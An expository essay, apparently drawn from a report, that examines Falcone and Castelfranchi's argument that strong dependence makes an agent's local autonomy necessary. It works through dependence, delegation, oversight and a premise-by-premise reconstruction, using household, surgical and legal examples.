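# Strong dependence and the necessity of autonomy: why some tasks can be delegated only to an agent with local control

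## Delegation, autonomy and control

In delegation, one party has a goal and relies on another to achieve all or part of it, as a patient relies on a surgeon or a driver on cruise control. The party with the goal is the delegator, and the person or machine it relies on is the agent. Economists and lawyers study delegation as much as computer scientists do, and much of their work is about how many of the decisions along the way the delegator should leave to the agent.

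Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi argued in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999) that for an important class of tasks, the delegator cannot choose how much to leave to the agent according to temperament or convenience. A manager makes that kind of choice when she leaves more to her staff because she is busy, or less because she is cautious.

### The claim of 1999

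Falcone and Castelfranchi claim that people will need software agents, and autonomous agents generally, mainly where they strongly depend on them. Strong dependence means that the delegator cannot do the task in the given time and circumstances, but the agent can. The delegator may lack local and up-to-date knowledge, expertise, the speed to react at the right moment, or a physical skill that works only if someone on the spot keeps correcting the movement. In these situations, they hold, the delegator has to delegate and the agent has to be autonomous, so a designer cannot treat autonomy as optional.

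They add that delegation can never be complete and control can never be lost altogether. This is partly a matter of trust, but also because goals, knowledge and competence are divided between the two parties, so an agent working entirely alone would lack what only the delegator has. On this view, people need autonomous artificial collaborators, and artificial agents need human collaboration and supervision.

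All of this takes up a single paragraph of their introduction. The rest of the paper sets out a vocabulary for delegation and help, and they never derive the claim step by step.

Castelfranchi, born in Rome in 1944, took a degree in humanities and, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*, joined the Institute of Psychology of Italy's National Research Council in 1971. He later became a professor of psychology at Siena and director of the council's Institute for Cognitive Sciences and Technologies. Falcone trained as a physicist before moving into artificial intelligence, and ISTC-CNR's page *Rino Falcone* lists him as a former director of the same institute and coordinator of its group on trust. The editors of a volume in Castelfranchi's honour, who are his former pupils and hardly neutral, count the theory of trust and delegation among his most influential contributions in their *Introduction*.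 They also note that he puts goals at the centre of everything the mind does. In their 1999 paper, he and Falcone accordingly define delegation primarily by what the two parties want and believe, and only secondarily by what passes between them.

They were arguing against the idea that agents exist to relieve people of boring and repetitive work. They name no opponent, but Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory had defended a version of that idea. Her 1994 article "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload", quoted in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, presents the software agent as a personal assistant. Three years later she publicly debated the matter with Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, who wanted software to show users everything at a glance and leave them in charge. In the published exchange, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997),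 Maes compared software agents with students and personal assistants. You delegate to such people, she said, "not because you can't deal with those tasks yourself" but because you have too much to do.

The contrast with Falcone and Castelfranchi is less sharp than that remark suggests. Maes also said that there would be tasks people "just cannot deal with" for lack of time or attention, and she stressed that the World Wide Web changes constantly and that no user controls it. Her user is close to a delegator who lacks up-to-date local knowledge. Still, her main reason for delegating was overload, and a person with fewer tasks could take the work back. Falcone and Castelfranchi had in mind people who could not take it back however much free time they had. More than twenty years later, Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi pursued the same interest in *Human-robot interaction through adjustable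 social autonomy*, which applied their approach to robots whose computations surpass anything a human could do.

Suppose a pipe bursts in an empty house whose owner lives abroad. A neighbour phones her, and she phones a plumber. The plumber can see which pipe has split and how far the water has spread. He also knows the trade, can act within minutes of noticing something, and has the hands and tools to do the work. The owner has none of these advantages and cannot get there in time, but only she knows what she can afford and that she plans to sell the house in the spring.

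### What the delegator hands over

Falcone and Castelfranchi define a task as a pair, τ = (α, g), in which α is an action and g is the state of the world that the action should bring about. Whoever delegates an action also delegates some result of it, and whoever delegates a result also delegates at least one action that produces it, even if the delegator does not know which action that will be. The owner who asks the plumber for "a dry house with running water" has delegated pipework that she could not describe.

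An action can be carried out correctly and still fail to produce the intended result. Alan Wexelblat photographed one of Shneiderman's debates with Maes using Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which focuses on whatever lies in a narrow area at the centre of the picture. Wexelblat did not know this and pointed the camera at the stage in general. It focused on a poster behind the speakers, and almost all the photographs were useless. Shneiderman concluded that agents do not always do what people expect, and that using them well takes some knowledge.

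The 1999 paper defines delegation very broadly. A delegates to B when A needs or likes an action of B's and includes it in A's own plan, whether or not B knows. If A merely sees that B is going to do something useful anyway, and counts on it, Falcone and Castelfranchi call this "weak delegation". If the two have an agreement, so that B knows of A's reliance, accepts the task and commits to doing it for A, they call it "strict delegation". Other writers define delegation more narrowly. *Delegation as a communicative act* treats it as something that one party does by addressing the other, which excludes silent reliance. The plumber's job counts as delegation under either definition.

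Weak delegation is unrelated to weak dependence. Weak delegation involves no request or agreement between the parties, whereas weak dependence is the condition of a delegator who could do the task but is better off relying on someone else. Suppose the neighbour closes the valve in the street to save his own garden from the flood, and the owner hears of this and relies on it. Her delegation is weak because she asked for nothing, but her dependence is strong because she could not have closed the valve from abroad. Conversely, someone who hires a cleaner under a written contract for a flat she could easily clean herself has made a strict delegation under weak dependence.

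### Closed and open delegation

A delegator can specify a task in more or less detail. In closed delegation, the delegator specifies the action fully and the agent only executes it, as in "turn the red handle under the sink clockwise until it stops." In open delegation, the delegator names a result, or an action abstract enough to take many forms, and the agent works out the rest, as in "stop the leak." Most real requests fall between the two.

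Delegation can also leave open when, or whether, the agent should act. Falcone and Castelfranchi give this the form "If it is the case, then does x", where nobody has told the agent what "the case" is. An owner who says "cut the power if you have to" leaves the plumber to judge what would make it necessary. If she says "cut the power if the water has reached the fuse box", she fixes the condition. Falcone and Castelfranchi note that the agent still has some latitude, because it has to find out whether the condition holds, which may itself take planning. The plumber might have to open a wall to see where the water has gone.

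With an open task, the plumber has to look for ways to do the repair and choose between them, as well as carry out his choice. The decisions about the task that the delegator leaves to the agent make up the agent's discretion. People often explain open delegation by the delegator's convenience or lack of skill. Falcone and Castelfranchi accept both explanations, but they think the fundamental reason is that the delegator does not know enough about the world and how it is changing to specify the action. Even a master plumber, if she were stranded abroad like the owner, could not say which joint to cut, because she could not see the pipe.

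Fully closed delegation may exist only as a definition. Falcone and Castelfranchi remark, "to be radical", that an autonomous agent always receives some openness along with the task, because it cannot avoid monitoring and adapting its own movements. Someone turning a stiff handle under a sink, for example, feels how much force it will bear. If every delegation to such an agent includes a little openness, then it is trivially true that some autonomy is necessary, but the claim that strong dependence requires more than this minimum still needs an argument.

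### Two meanings of autonomy

The word "autonomy" has two meanings in this literature, and the claim becomes muddled if one slides between them.

In one sense, an autonomous party is self-sufficient and does not need others to reach its goals. This kind of autonomy is always relative. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, describe an agent as autonomous from others with respect to a particular resource and goal, and otherwise as dependent on them. The plumber is autonomous from the owner for tools, which he brings in his van, but depends on her for the key to the front door.

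In the other sense an autonomous party is free to decide, and Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish three levels of this freedom:

| Level | What the agent may decide | The plumber |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Nothing beyond carrying out a plan that the delegator has fully specified | Replaces the joint that the owner has named, with the part that she has named |
| Planning | How to reach a result that the delegator has set | Chooses between patching the pipe and replacing a length of it |
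| Goals | Which goals to have or to look for | Decides that the house needs a new boiler as well |

They then set aside goals that the agent pursues for itself, such as a plumber's goal of raising his bill by prolonging the job, and assume that the agent wants to help. This simplifies the analysis considerably, but it also means that their conclusions about autonomy so far hold only for agents with no interests of their own at stake.

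An agent can have either kind of autonomy without the other. A plumber may need the owner's key, money and permission to enter, and still choose every step of the repair. Another plumber may bring everything he needs but have orders to do nothing except close a valve. According to the 1999 claim, the agent must have autonomy in the sense of freedom to decide because the delegator lacks autonomy in the sense of self-sufficiency, an inference that is not true by definition.

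Falcone and Castelfranchi acknowledge that freedom to decide has a drawback. The better an agent is at solving problems and choosing between alternatives, the less promptly and passively it obeys, and the more likely it is to produce something the delegator didn't expect. This can happen without ill will. Suppose a householder asks a plumber to solder a split pipe. If he does only that, he gives what Falcone and Castelfranchi call literal help. If he also lags the neighbouring pipes, he gives overhelp. If he finds the copper too corroded to solder and fits a plastic length instead, he gives critical help, and if he lags the neighbouring pipes as well, critical overhelp. He may even find wet wiring behind the wall, decide that the householder's safety matters more than her water supply, and cap the pipe, leaving the house without water. This is hyper-critical help, in which the agent serves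 an interest the delegator had overlooked but neither performs the action nor fully achieves the result she asked for.

Any of these may be welcome. But suppose the plumber, meaning well, replaces every old pipe in the house. This might be money well spent if the owner planned to live there another twenty years, but it could be a serious waste if the owner is about to sell, and the plumber had no way of knowing the owner's plans. Falcone and Castelfranchi call such conflicts collaborative because they arise from an agent's wish to help more than the delegator asked.

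The agent can also hand decisions back. *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent* (Falcone, 2001) calls the adjustment of autonomy "bilateral" because both the delegator and the agent can widen or narrow what the agent may decide. The agent may narrow it, for instance, because it has less confidence in itself than the delegator has. A plumber hands a decision back when he phones the customer before opening the kitchen wall.

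### Local control and oversight

"Control" is the term most easily misread, because Falcone and Castelfranchi use it in three senses. When they say that a physical skill may require a "local control-loop", the control belongs to the agent. Elsewhere in the same paper, they use "control" to mean the delegator's monitoring and intervention. Their formal definition is narrower and covers only an action that checks whether another action has succeeded. The delegator may keep this check, assign it to someone else or give it up.

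Two separate terms avoid confusion over the word "control". Local control is the agent's power to choose and correct its actions during the task, based on what it observes, without prior approval. A plumber has it if he can tighten a fitting, see that it still leaks and try another without calling anyone. Oversight is the delegator's control over the agent, and it requires both feedback on the task and the power to intervene in time. If the owner receives a photograph of the finished repair after the plasterer has closed the wall, she has feedback but it is too late to act on it. If she can call the plumber and tell him to stop, but has no idea what he is doing, she can intervene but has no grounds for doing so. Neither arrangement is oversight, though either might be called "control" in ordinary speech.

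Under the 1999 claim, the agent must have local control and the delegator must keep oversight. Both conditions can hold at the same time, but they look contradictory when the word "control" is used for both.

Falcone and Castelfranchi's measure of autonomy somewhat blurs the distinction between letting an agent decide and leaving it unsupervised. They say an agent's autonomy grows as the task becomes less specified, as the delegator leaves it more decisions, and as the delegator gives up check-ups or entrusts them to the agent. By that measure, a plumber whose work the owner inspects is less autonomous than one whose work nobody inspects, even if both make the same decisions. But strong dependence gives no obvious reason to drop the inspection. The owner should let the plumber choose where to cut because she lacks his eyes, training, speed and hands, but she can still follow the work on a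 video call, ready to stop him before he orders new pipes for the whole house.

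## Strong dependence and weak dependence

The 1999 claim covers only delegators who strongly depend on an agent. Falcone and Castelfranchi took the terms "strong dependence" and "weak dependence" from earlier work. They credit weak dependence to a 1993 article on commitments and conventions by the computer scientist Nicholas Jennings. For strong dependence, they cite a 1995 book by Rosaria Conte and Castelfranchi and a 1994 conference paper, *A Social Reasoning Mechanism Based On Dependence Networks*, by Sichman, Conte and colleagues, including Castelfranchi.

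The idea behind the conference paper goes back to Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta, who analysed dependence between autonomous agents in 1992. Their school wanted to explain why an autonomous agent would deal with others at all, and answered that others can do things for it that it cannot do for itself. Sichman (1998), in *DEPINT*, contrasts this with game theory, where other agents mainly limit what one can achieve and the problem is to avoid interfering with each other. If agents have different skills, the presence of others increases what each can achieve.

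A doctoral student registering at his university illustrates the difference between strong and weak dependence. He can get the form and fill it in, but only his supervisor can sign the box for the supervisor's agreement. Sichman and Demazeau, in *Exploiting Social Reasoning to Deal with Agency Level Inconsistency*, use this example to argue that self-sufficiency is the exception among human beings. They write only of "dependence", but the student's dependence is plainly strong, because he could not sign for his supervisor however much free time he had.

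### Actions, resources and plans

*On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sichman and Demazeau, 2001) formally defines autonomy in terms of plans, using the word to mean self-sufficiency rather than freedom to decide. A plan consists of a goal and a sequence of actions, each of which may use resources. An agent is autonomous for a goal with respect to actions if it has the goal and can perform every action in at least one plan for it. It is autonomous with respect to resources if it controls all the resources that at least one plan uses.

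She is dependent, by contrast, when she has the goal and there are plans for it, but every plan contains an action she cannot perform, or every plan uses a resource she does not control.

Sichman and Demazeau distinguish the two shortages because they have different remedies. If you need to translate a word and know someone who speaks the language and owns a dictionary, you can ask him to translate it, which interrupts his work, or borrow the dictionary and do it yourself. A delegator who lacks only a resource may be able to borrow it and do the task herself. The owner of the flooded house could not mend the pipe even if she borrowed all the plumber's tools.

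Sichman and Demazeau's definition of full self-sufficiency has a small gap. It requires an agent to be autonomous with respect to both actions and resources, but allows a different plan for each. Suppose the owner of a flooding kitchen knows how to fit a repair clamp but has no clamp, and has a blowtorch and solder but cannot solder. She can perform every action in the first plan and has every resource for the second, so the definition counts her as self-sufficient even though she can carry out neither plan. Requiring a single plan that she can carry out with what she has would close the gap.

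A person who cannot reach a goal alone is dependent, but not necessarily on anyone in particular. In Sichman's example of a research laboratory, a telecommunications expert has to review a paper on software engineering, which neither he nor anyone else in the laboratory is able to do. He has no one to delegate the review to, so his inability alone does not amount to strong dependence.

An owner who has no idea how pipes are mended has no plan of her own, and Sichman and Demazeau put people without a plan in a separate class from people who depend on others. But their definitions also allow one person's dependence to be worked out from another person's plans. Judged by the plumber's plans, which include soldering, she depends on him. This matters for the 1999 claim because a delegator who lacks expertise will often lack the plan as well as the skill. Lacking a plan also puts her in a weak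 position, since Sichman expects people who have a goal but no plan to be inclined to accept any proposal that promises to achieve it.

In *A Formal View of Social Dependence Networks*, d'Inverno and Luck (1996) rewrote the 1994 definitions in a software specification language and found them too broad. For example, suppose the leak can be stopped either by closing the valve in the street or by soldering the pipe. The neighbour can close the valve but cannot solder, while the plumber can do both. Under the original definition, the owner depends on both people because each can perform some action in some plan. D'Inverno and Luck consider it more accurate to say that the neighbour might be able to help. They reserve real dependence for cases in which every plan contains an action that the other party can perform and the delegator cannot. Here, only the plumber meets that condition, but he is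 not necessarily indispensable, since a second plumber would meet it too.

They also remark that someone who could carry out a plan alone may still involve others out of laziness, for efficiency, or to spread responsibility. This is weak dependence, though they do not use the term.

### Power, context and time

Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, returned to the subject in 2022 with a more compact definition. A party has power over a task if it has the ability and the resources to bring about the result in a given context, c, at a given time, t. Then i depends on j for the task τ when i lacks this power and j has it:

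ObjDep(i, j, τ, c, t) = LoPow(i, τ, c, t) ∧ Pow(j, τ, c, t)

They call this "objective dependence", which is another name for strong dependence. The definition includes the context and the time, so it makes no sense to ask whether someone depends on a plumber in general.

Power rarely guarantees success, so Falcone and Castelfranchi add a degree of ability, the probability of completing the task. Anyone who has the power has a degree of ability above a high threshold, and anyone who lacks it falls below a lower one. Falcone and Castelfranchi leave it uncertain whether someone between the two thresholds has the power.

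In this example, the upper threshold for power is 0.9 and the lower is 0.3. The owner, who is abroad, has a 0.05 chance of getting the pipe mended tonight by her own efforts, such as talking a passer-by through it over the phone. The plumber has a 0.95 chance. She lacks the power to get it mended and he has it, so she strongly depends on him. The neighbour, who once mended a tap, has a 0.6 chance. This falls between the thresholds, so the definition doesn't determine whether she depends on him.

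Read strictly, the formulas do not allow such a neighbour. Falcone and Castelfranchi define lack of power as the negation of power. With an ability of 0.6, the neighbour does not have the power, so he must lack it, but lacking it requires an ability below 0.3. The simplest fix is to drop this definition and treat power and lack of power as two ends of a scale, with cases in between.

Many real decisions fall between the two thresholds. If no plumber can come before morning, the owner should probably ring the neighbour, because 0.6 is much better than 0.05 when the ceiling may come down. The definition does not fix the thresholds at 0.9 and 0.3. A delegator who can accept a botched repair can set the upper threshold at 0.5, and then she depends on the neighbour as well. If failure would be serious, she will want it higher.

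If a wall needs repainting, however, the owner could do it herself with a probability of 0.95, given a free weekend at home. She therefore has the power to do it, and the formula does not apply. She may still hire a painter because he is quicker and neater, and then she depends on him weakly.

Time can turn one kind of dependence into the other. Suppose the pipe is only dripping into a bucket, so that the repair can wait. The owner's chances, again invented, might then run as follows:

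| Time allowed | Owner's ability | Plumber's ability | Owner's dependence on the plumber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight | 0.05 | 0.95 | Strong |
| Two weeks | 0.55 | 0.97 | Undetermined |
| Six months | 0.93 | 0.98 | Weak, if hiring him still suits her better |

In two weeks she can fly home and watch some instructional videos, and in six months she can take an evening course and practise on scrap copper. A shorter deadline can also make dependence strong. If the owner is still abroad the day before a photographer comes to take pictures of the house for the sale, she strongly depends on someone else to paint a wall that she could easily have painted last month.

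The agent's power also varies with time and context. A plumber who cannot come until Thursday has no power over a task that must be finished tonight, however skilled he is. If every plumber in town is busy until then, the owner does not strongly depend on any of them for tonight's repair, because none of them can do it.

### What the delegator believes

All of this holds whether or not anyone knows it, but a delegator acts on what she thinks she needs. Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore define subjective dependence as her belief that she lacks the power to do a task and that the other party has it. She can be wrong about either. An owner who overrates her own skill will try a repair she cannot make before she calls anyone, and one who underrates the neighbour will wait for a plumber when the neighbour could have fixed the leak. The opposite mistakes lead people to rely on an agent who cannot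 do the job, sometimes for work they could have done themselves.

Objective dependence determines whether relying on the agent will succeed, while believed dependence determines whom the delegator approaches and what she is willing to offer.

A person can't use a power she doesn't know she has. Suppose the previous owner of the house installed a water valve that can be closed by telephone, but never mentioned it. The present owner could shut off the water from abroad, but she has no reason to try. When she finds the manual, she becomes less dependent without gaining a new skill or tool. Falcone and Castelfranchi count this as a real gain in power that comes from awareness alone.

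Sometimes neither side notices a dependence. In their 1995 paper, Sichman and Demazeau worked through the possible combinations of beliefs between two agents and found cases where one agent needs the other but does not realise it, and so never asks. The other can reach the same goal alone and has no reason to make contact. For example, someone with a flooded home may not realise that a retired plumber two doors down could help, and the plumber, whose own pipes work, may never hear of the flood.

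An agent can also manipulate others' beliefs about dependence. Falcone and Castelfranchi list several ways an agent can make itself more needed. It can deprive the other party of a skill or resource, or lead that party to believe it is missing. It can also induce a new goal that the other party cannot reach alone, or disparage its competitors. A plumber who tells every customer that only a specialist may touch a compression fitting leads them to believe they lack a necessary skill, whether or not they do. This is awkward for a delegator who lacks expertise, because the expert is often the person best placed to tell her whether she needs one.

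### Alternatives and bargaining power

Two owners can depend on a plumber equally strongly and still be in very different positions. One difference is how many agents could do the job. In what Falcone and Castelfranchi call OR-dependence, any one of several agents is enough. In AND-dependence the delegator needs all of them. Suppose each tradesman has a 0.8 chance of being free tonight, independently of the others. If the owner needs any one of three plumbers, her chance of finding help is 1 − 0.2³, or about 0.99. If she needs a plumber, an electrician and a locksmith together, it is 0.8³, or about 0.51. Each of the three can also hold up the whole repair, and a shrewd locksmith will notice. (In a hard frost the plumbers are all busy at once, so the first figure is too cheerful.)

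Whether the agent needs the delegator also matters. Two parties are mutually dependent when they need each other for the same goal, and reciprocally dependent when they need each other for different goals. Sichman reports that Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta showed that mutual dependence leads to cooperation and reciprocal dependence to exchange.

The doctoral student's supervisor wants him registered because she needs his help in her research team. Their dependence is mutual because they need each other for the same goal, and if either lets the other down, both fail. Most dealings with tradesmen are reciprocal, with each side pursuing a different goal. The owner wants a dry house and the plumber wants to be paid. Either could take what they need and give nothing back, which is why people ask for deposits and withhold final payments. Sichman therefore ranks a partner in mutual dependence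 above one in reciprocal dependence. He also prefers a partner who already knows about the dependence, because then nobody has to persuade them of it.

If the delegator depends on an agent who doesn't depend on her, she has nothing to bargain with. In their 2022 paper, Falcone and Castelfranchi measure her bargaining power. For each agent who can do her task and also depends on her for a task of his own, they multiply his ability at her task by her ability at his, then divide by one plus the number of rivals competing for his help. They add up the results.

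If the plumber's ability is 0.95 and the owner's ability to pay him is 1, her potential for negotiation is 0.95 when he has no other customers. If three other households are also offering him money, it drops to 0.95 ÷ 4, or about 0.24. A second plumber with the same skill and as many rival customers raises it to about 0.48. If nobody who can mend the pipe wants anything from her, it is zero. She is equally incapable of mending the pipe in all four situations, so strong dependence alone does not determine how good a deal the delegator will get.

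### Is every inability only a high cost?

The line between strong and weak dependence is less firm than the formula suggests. When Falcone and Castelfranchi put the 2022 definition into words, they include actions and resources that the delegator has but finds "less convenient to use". By that wording, the owner depends on the painter in the same sense as she depends on the plumber. Sichman's summary is looser still, with one agent depending on another who can facilitate or prevent the achievement of its goals. The 1999 claim requires the formula, because convenience cannot make delegation necessary.

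How one describes the goal also affects whether dependence is strong or weak. In the 1999 paper, Falcone and Castelfranchi observe that a delegator may need the agent for goals such as saving time or effort. The owner can paint the wall, but not while spending the same weekend at the seaside. If one describes her goal as "a painted wall and a free weekend", her weak dependence on the painter becomes strong. Rewriting goals this way can make almost any delegation look unavoidable. To prevent this, one has to define the task first and treat the saved weekend as a reason for delegating it.

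Conversely, an economist may object that strong dependence does not exist, because every inability is only a high cost. On this view, the owner could have trained as a plumber years ago, or she could charter a plane tonight. She hires someone because it is cheaper, just as she does for the wall, and the two cases differ only in price.

The economist Oliver Williamson made a similar argument about trust, holding that talk of trust adds nothing to a calculation of risk. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) replied with the example of an anxious father whose daughter is out with a boy from her brother's school. The father will ask his son what the boy is like, rather than how likely he is to harm her, because the answer gives him grounds for an estimate and some idea of what to do. The same can be said of costs. If doing the repair herself would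 cost the owner €30,000, that figure does not show whether she lacks skill, tools or time, and each shortage calls for a different response.

This shows that a price leaves out useful information, but not that necessity is more than a high price. A better reply is that necessity is relative to a deadline and a budget. Let B be the most the delegator can spend, A the price of relying on the agent, and S the least it would cost her to do the task herself by the deadline, with S infinite if she cannot meet it. Strong dependence means that A ≤ B < S, and weak dependence means that A < S ≤ B.

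Suppose the owner can spend €3,000. A painter charges €450, whereas painting the wall herself would cost €810 for a flight home, the paint and two days' unpaid leave, so her dependence on the painter is weak. The plumber charges €400. If the repair has to be finished in an hour and she is a thousand kilometres away, no amount of money would get her there in time. The economist's description fails here because there is no cost of doing the repair herself to compare with the plumber's fee. Sichman and Demazeau argue more generally in their 2001 article that an agent must ask whether a plan is feasible before asking what it costs. In their example, a researcher might save time by writing a paper with the typesetting program LaTeX, but the time saved is irrelevant if nobody in the laboratory knows LaTeX.

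The economist can fall back on the cases where S is finite but larger than B. If the owner has until tomorrow evening, €30,000 might buy a chartered plane, a set of tools and enough hurried tuition to fit a clamp. She depends strongly on the plumber because she has only €3,000, while a millionaire with the same leak would depend on him weakly. One answer is that spending the €30,000 would not make her self-sufficient, because she would then depend on a pilot and a teacher. But this answer does not cover every case, and the economist is right that little changes when a cost rises from €2,990 to €3,010.

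The distinction still holds despite the objection, but in a more modest form. Once the deadline and budget are fixed, whether the delegator has any way to do the task herself is a matter of fact. But delegators can often move the deadline or raise the budget, and someone who says "I have to delegate this" may mean that she has decided not to pay for the alternative. The 1999 claim is safest when circumstances set a limit that no amount of money could extend, as a burst pipe does.

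### Hard and soft interdependence

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, who study how people and robots work together, make a similar distinction between "hard" and "soft" interdependence. Interdependence is hard if the task cannot succeed without the other party's contribution, and soft if the contribution is unnecessary but would improve performance.

Hard interdependence corresponds closely to strong dependence, except that it can cover both directions at once, as when the owner needs the plumber to do the work and the plumber needs her key. Soft interdependence corresponds less closely to weak dependence. Weak dependence concerns the choice to hand over a task, whereas soft interdependence concerns help between parties who are already working together, regardless of which of them could have managed alone.

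Two people can therefore depend on each other in the same job, one strongly and the other weakly. The owner strongly depends on the plumber for the repair, while the plumber weakly depends on the owner for help finding the leak. He could find it without her by opening one wall after another, but if she remembers that the last repair was behind the washing machine, he may have to open only one.

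## When dependence makes the agent's autonomy necessary

Somebody has to let the plumber into the house before he can open any walls. If the owner is abroad and left her only spare key with the neighbour, she strongly depends on the neighbour too, because he can unlock the door tonight and she cannot. But she leaves him nothing to decide, since anyone else with the key would turn it just as he does. Falcone and Castelfranchi infer the agent's autonomy directly from strong dependence, but the neighbour's case shows that someone can strongly depend on an agent without leaving it any decisions.

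### Dependence without discretion

A builder who cannot lift a two-tonne water tank onto a roof herself can use a crane. She works the levers, and the crane makes no decisions. Falcone and Castelfranchi allow for such cases, since they accept that a person can delegate to something without a mind. Even if the crane is only a tool and the builder really depends on its owner, a delegator can also use a person much as she would use a tool. Institutional Robotics' *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a blog post on Conte and Castelfranchi's 1995 book, notes that agents can treat other agents as resources. The owner treats the neighbour this way when all she needs from him is the key.

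Suppose she later sells the house, and the sale is valid only once a clerk at the land registry signs the transfer. The clerk has to sign if four listed documents are in the file, and they are. Nobody else's signature will do, so she depends on him as strongly as she did on the plumber. The doctoral student's supervisor, by contrast, has to decide whether to sign, because her signature records her agreement.

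The neighbour and the clerk could refuse. This gives the neighbour power over the owner, since he could ask for a favour before opening the door. But she has not left it to him to judge whether the door should be open.

Sichman's simulated research laboratory contains a similar dependence. One researcher can write his article on multi-agent systems but cannot process it in LaTeX, so he depends on colleagues to typeset it. Sichman represents each colleague by goals, actions, resources and plans, which are enough to determine who depends on whom but not how much anyone may decide.

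In all these cases the delegator knows exactly what should happen and lacks only the means to bring it about.

### The missing premises

To show that the agent's autonomy is necessary, the argument has to connect what the delegator lacks with the choice of action. This report introduces the following reconstruction, including its three alternatives to local control. Falcone and Castelfranchi did not set out their claim in this form.

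1. The delegator lacks something that the task requires, and the agent has it.
2. What she lacks bears on which action to take, or when to take it.
3. She cannot put the choice into instructions beforehand.
4. The agent cannot send the choice back to her and get a usable answer in time.
5. She cannot acquire what she lacks in time.

Therefore, if the task is to succeed, the agent must choose.

The first premise restates strong dependence. The second excludes the crane, the neighbour and the clerk. Let *s* be a condition that the agent may find on the spot, and let A(*s*) be the set of actions that would achieve the result in that condition. The second premise holds if no single action belongs to A(*s*) for every *s* that might occur. For example, a plumber has to cut where the pipe has split, and no single place is right both when the split is behind the washing machine and when it is under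 the bath. But if the task is only to stop the water, closing the valve in the street works wherever the split is, and the owner can order it without knowing anything about the pipe.

The last three premises each rule out one alternative to local control: instructing the agent fully in advance, steering it from a distance during the task, and acquiring the missing capacity oneself. The delegator has no other way to keep the choice, because she must make it before the task begins, during the task from where she is, or after putting herself in a position to do the work. If a third party chooses instead, such as a foreman standing beside the plumber, then the foreman is the agent who needs the freedom to choose.

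The plumber's autonomy is necessary only if the owner wants the task done and is unwilling to leave the choice to chance. If she would rather have a ruined ceiling than let a stranger cut into her walls, she does not have to give the plumber any autonomy.

Courts have long used similar conditions to decide when an agent may act without instructions. In *De Pasquale v. Societa De M. S. Maria* (Stearns, 1934), the officers of a Rhode Island benefit society had hired a lawyer without the members' approval while an injunction barred them from calling a meeting. Stearns upheld the lawyer's claim for payment by the society. The rule he quoted applies when the agent's terms make no provision for an unforeseen situation and communicating with the principal (the delegator) is impracticable. The agent may then do what he reasonably believes necessary to prevent substantial loss.

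The rule covers what an agent may do, whereas the argument concerns whether the task can succeed any other way. Still, the law's history shows how much the argument depends on its fourth premise. According to Lord Goff in the House of Lords (1989), the oldest common-law cases concerned masters of ships far away who could not reach the shipowner for long periods, and modern communications have overcome that difficulty. A shipowner at home depends on the master to sail the ship as much as ever, but the master no longer has to decide alone whether to sell a damaged cargo, because he can ask.

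### The burst pipe, decision by decision

All five premises hold for the decision about where to cut the pipe. The owner cannot see the split, and the right place to cut depends on where the split is and how far the copper around it has corroded. Nobody could have specified the place before the plumber opened the wall. He could call her within seconds, but she would have no basis for an answer, and the water would keep running while she thought. She cannot train as a plumber or fly home before the ceiling collapses.

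The decision to replace all the old pipes in the house is different, because it can wait a week once the plumber has stopped the leak. He knows what condition the pipes are in, but he can send the owner photographs and a price, and she can weigh them against her plan to sell.

The premises therefore have to be tested separately for each decision. The question of whether "the repair" requires an autonomous plumber covers both decisions, and the answer is different for each.

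### A thermostat, a surgeon and a courier

The argument fails at a different premise in each of three harder cases, and for the surgeon and the courier it fails only for some decisions.

| Decision | Premise that fails | Must the agent choose? |
|---|---|---|
| When a thermostat should switch on the boiler | 3: a rule settles it beforehand | No |
| Whether a surgeon should remove a dangerous growth that cannot wait | None | Yes |
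| Whether a surgeon should treat a condition that can wait | 4: the patient can wake up and answer | No |
| What a courier's sealed letter should say | 2: what the sender lacks has no bearing on it | No |
| Which road a courier should take when a bridge is down | None, if he cannot call the sender | Yes |

A householder who wants her bedroom at 20 °C all night depends strongly on the thermostat, because she cannot watch a thermometer in her sleep. She does not know the temperature at each moment, which determines when the boiler should run, but she can decide beforehand that it should turn on below 19.5 °C and off above 20.5 °C. Falcone and Castelfranchi grant some latitude to an agent that has to find out whether a condition holds, but a thermostat can do this without planning, using a metal strip that bends with the heat.

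This raises a difficulty for the 1999 claim, which includes a physical skill requiring "some local control-loop" among the reasons why an agent must be autonomous. A thermostat is part of such a loop, but it corrects the temperature without choosing anything, because its owner made all the decisions when she set the dial. A control loop requires discretion only if nobody can write its rule in advance.

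Falcone and Castelfranchi also credit an agent with initiative when its relation with its environment, rather than a command, triggers the action. By that description the thermostat has initiative, though they put "decide" in inverted commas. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, had already distinguished between autonomy from other agents and autonomy from stimuli. The thermostat has only the first kind, because it works independently of its sleeping owner but the temperature determines everything it does.

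A patient under general anaesthetic lacks the surgeon's training, cannot see or perform the operation, and cannot be consulted during it. This dependence does not necessarily mean that the surgeon must decide everything. In *The ear, the tube, and the testis*, Wheeler describes three cases in which surgeons found something unexpected during an operation. Mrs Mohr had agreed to surgery on her right ear, but the surgeon found the left in a worse state and operated on that one instead. Mrs Murray's obstetrician found fibroids during a caesarean section, thought another pregnancy would be very risky and sterilised her. Mr Marshall's surgeon was repairing a hernia when he found a grossly diseased testis that appeared malignant, and removed it.

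All three patients objected, but only Marshall lost in court. The judges accepted that his surgeon had to act at once to prevent serious harm or death. The ear operation and the sterilisation could have waited until the patient was awake, so the fourth premise fails in those cases. All three surgeons knew far more than their patients about the disease, but two of them still lost, so superior knowledge alone did not entitle a surgeon to decide.

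Patients can also make some decisions in advance. In *Malette v. Shulman* (Ontario Court of Appeal, 1990), a doctor had given blood to an unconscious accident victim who carried a card refusing transfusions. He argued that he had been unable to advise her. The court replied that her instructions were meant for exactly this situation. She could not answer, treat herself or wait, so every other premise of the argument held, but she had already made this choice.

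A courier with a sealed letter has nothing to decide about the message. The sender depends on him to cover a distance that she cannot cover in time, and the distance does not affect what she should write. But he may have to choose the route himself, for example if a flood has washed away a bridge and he has no way to call her.

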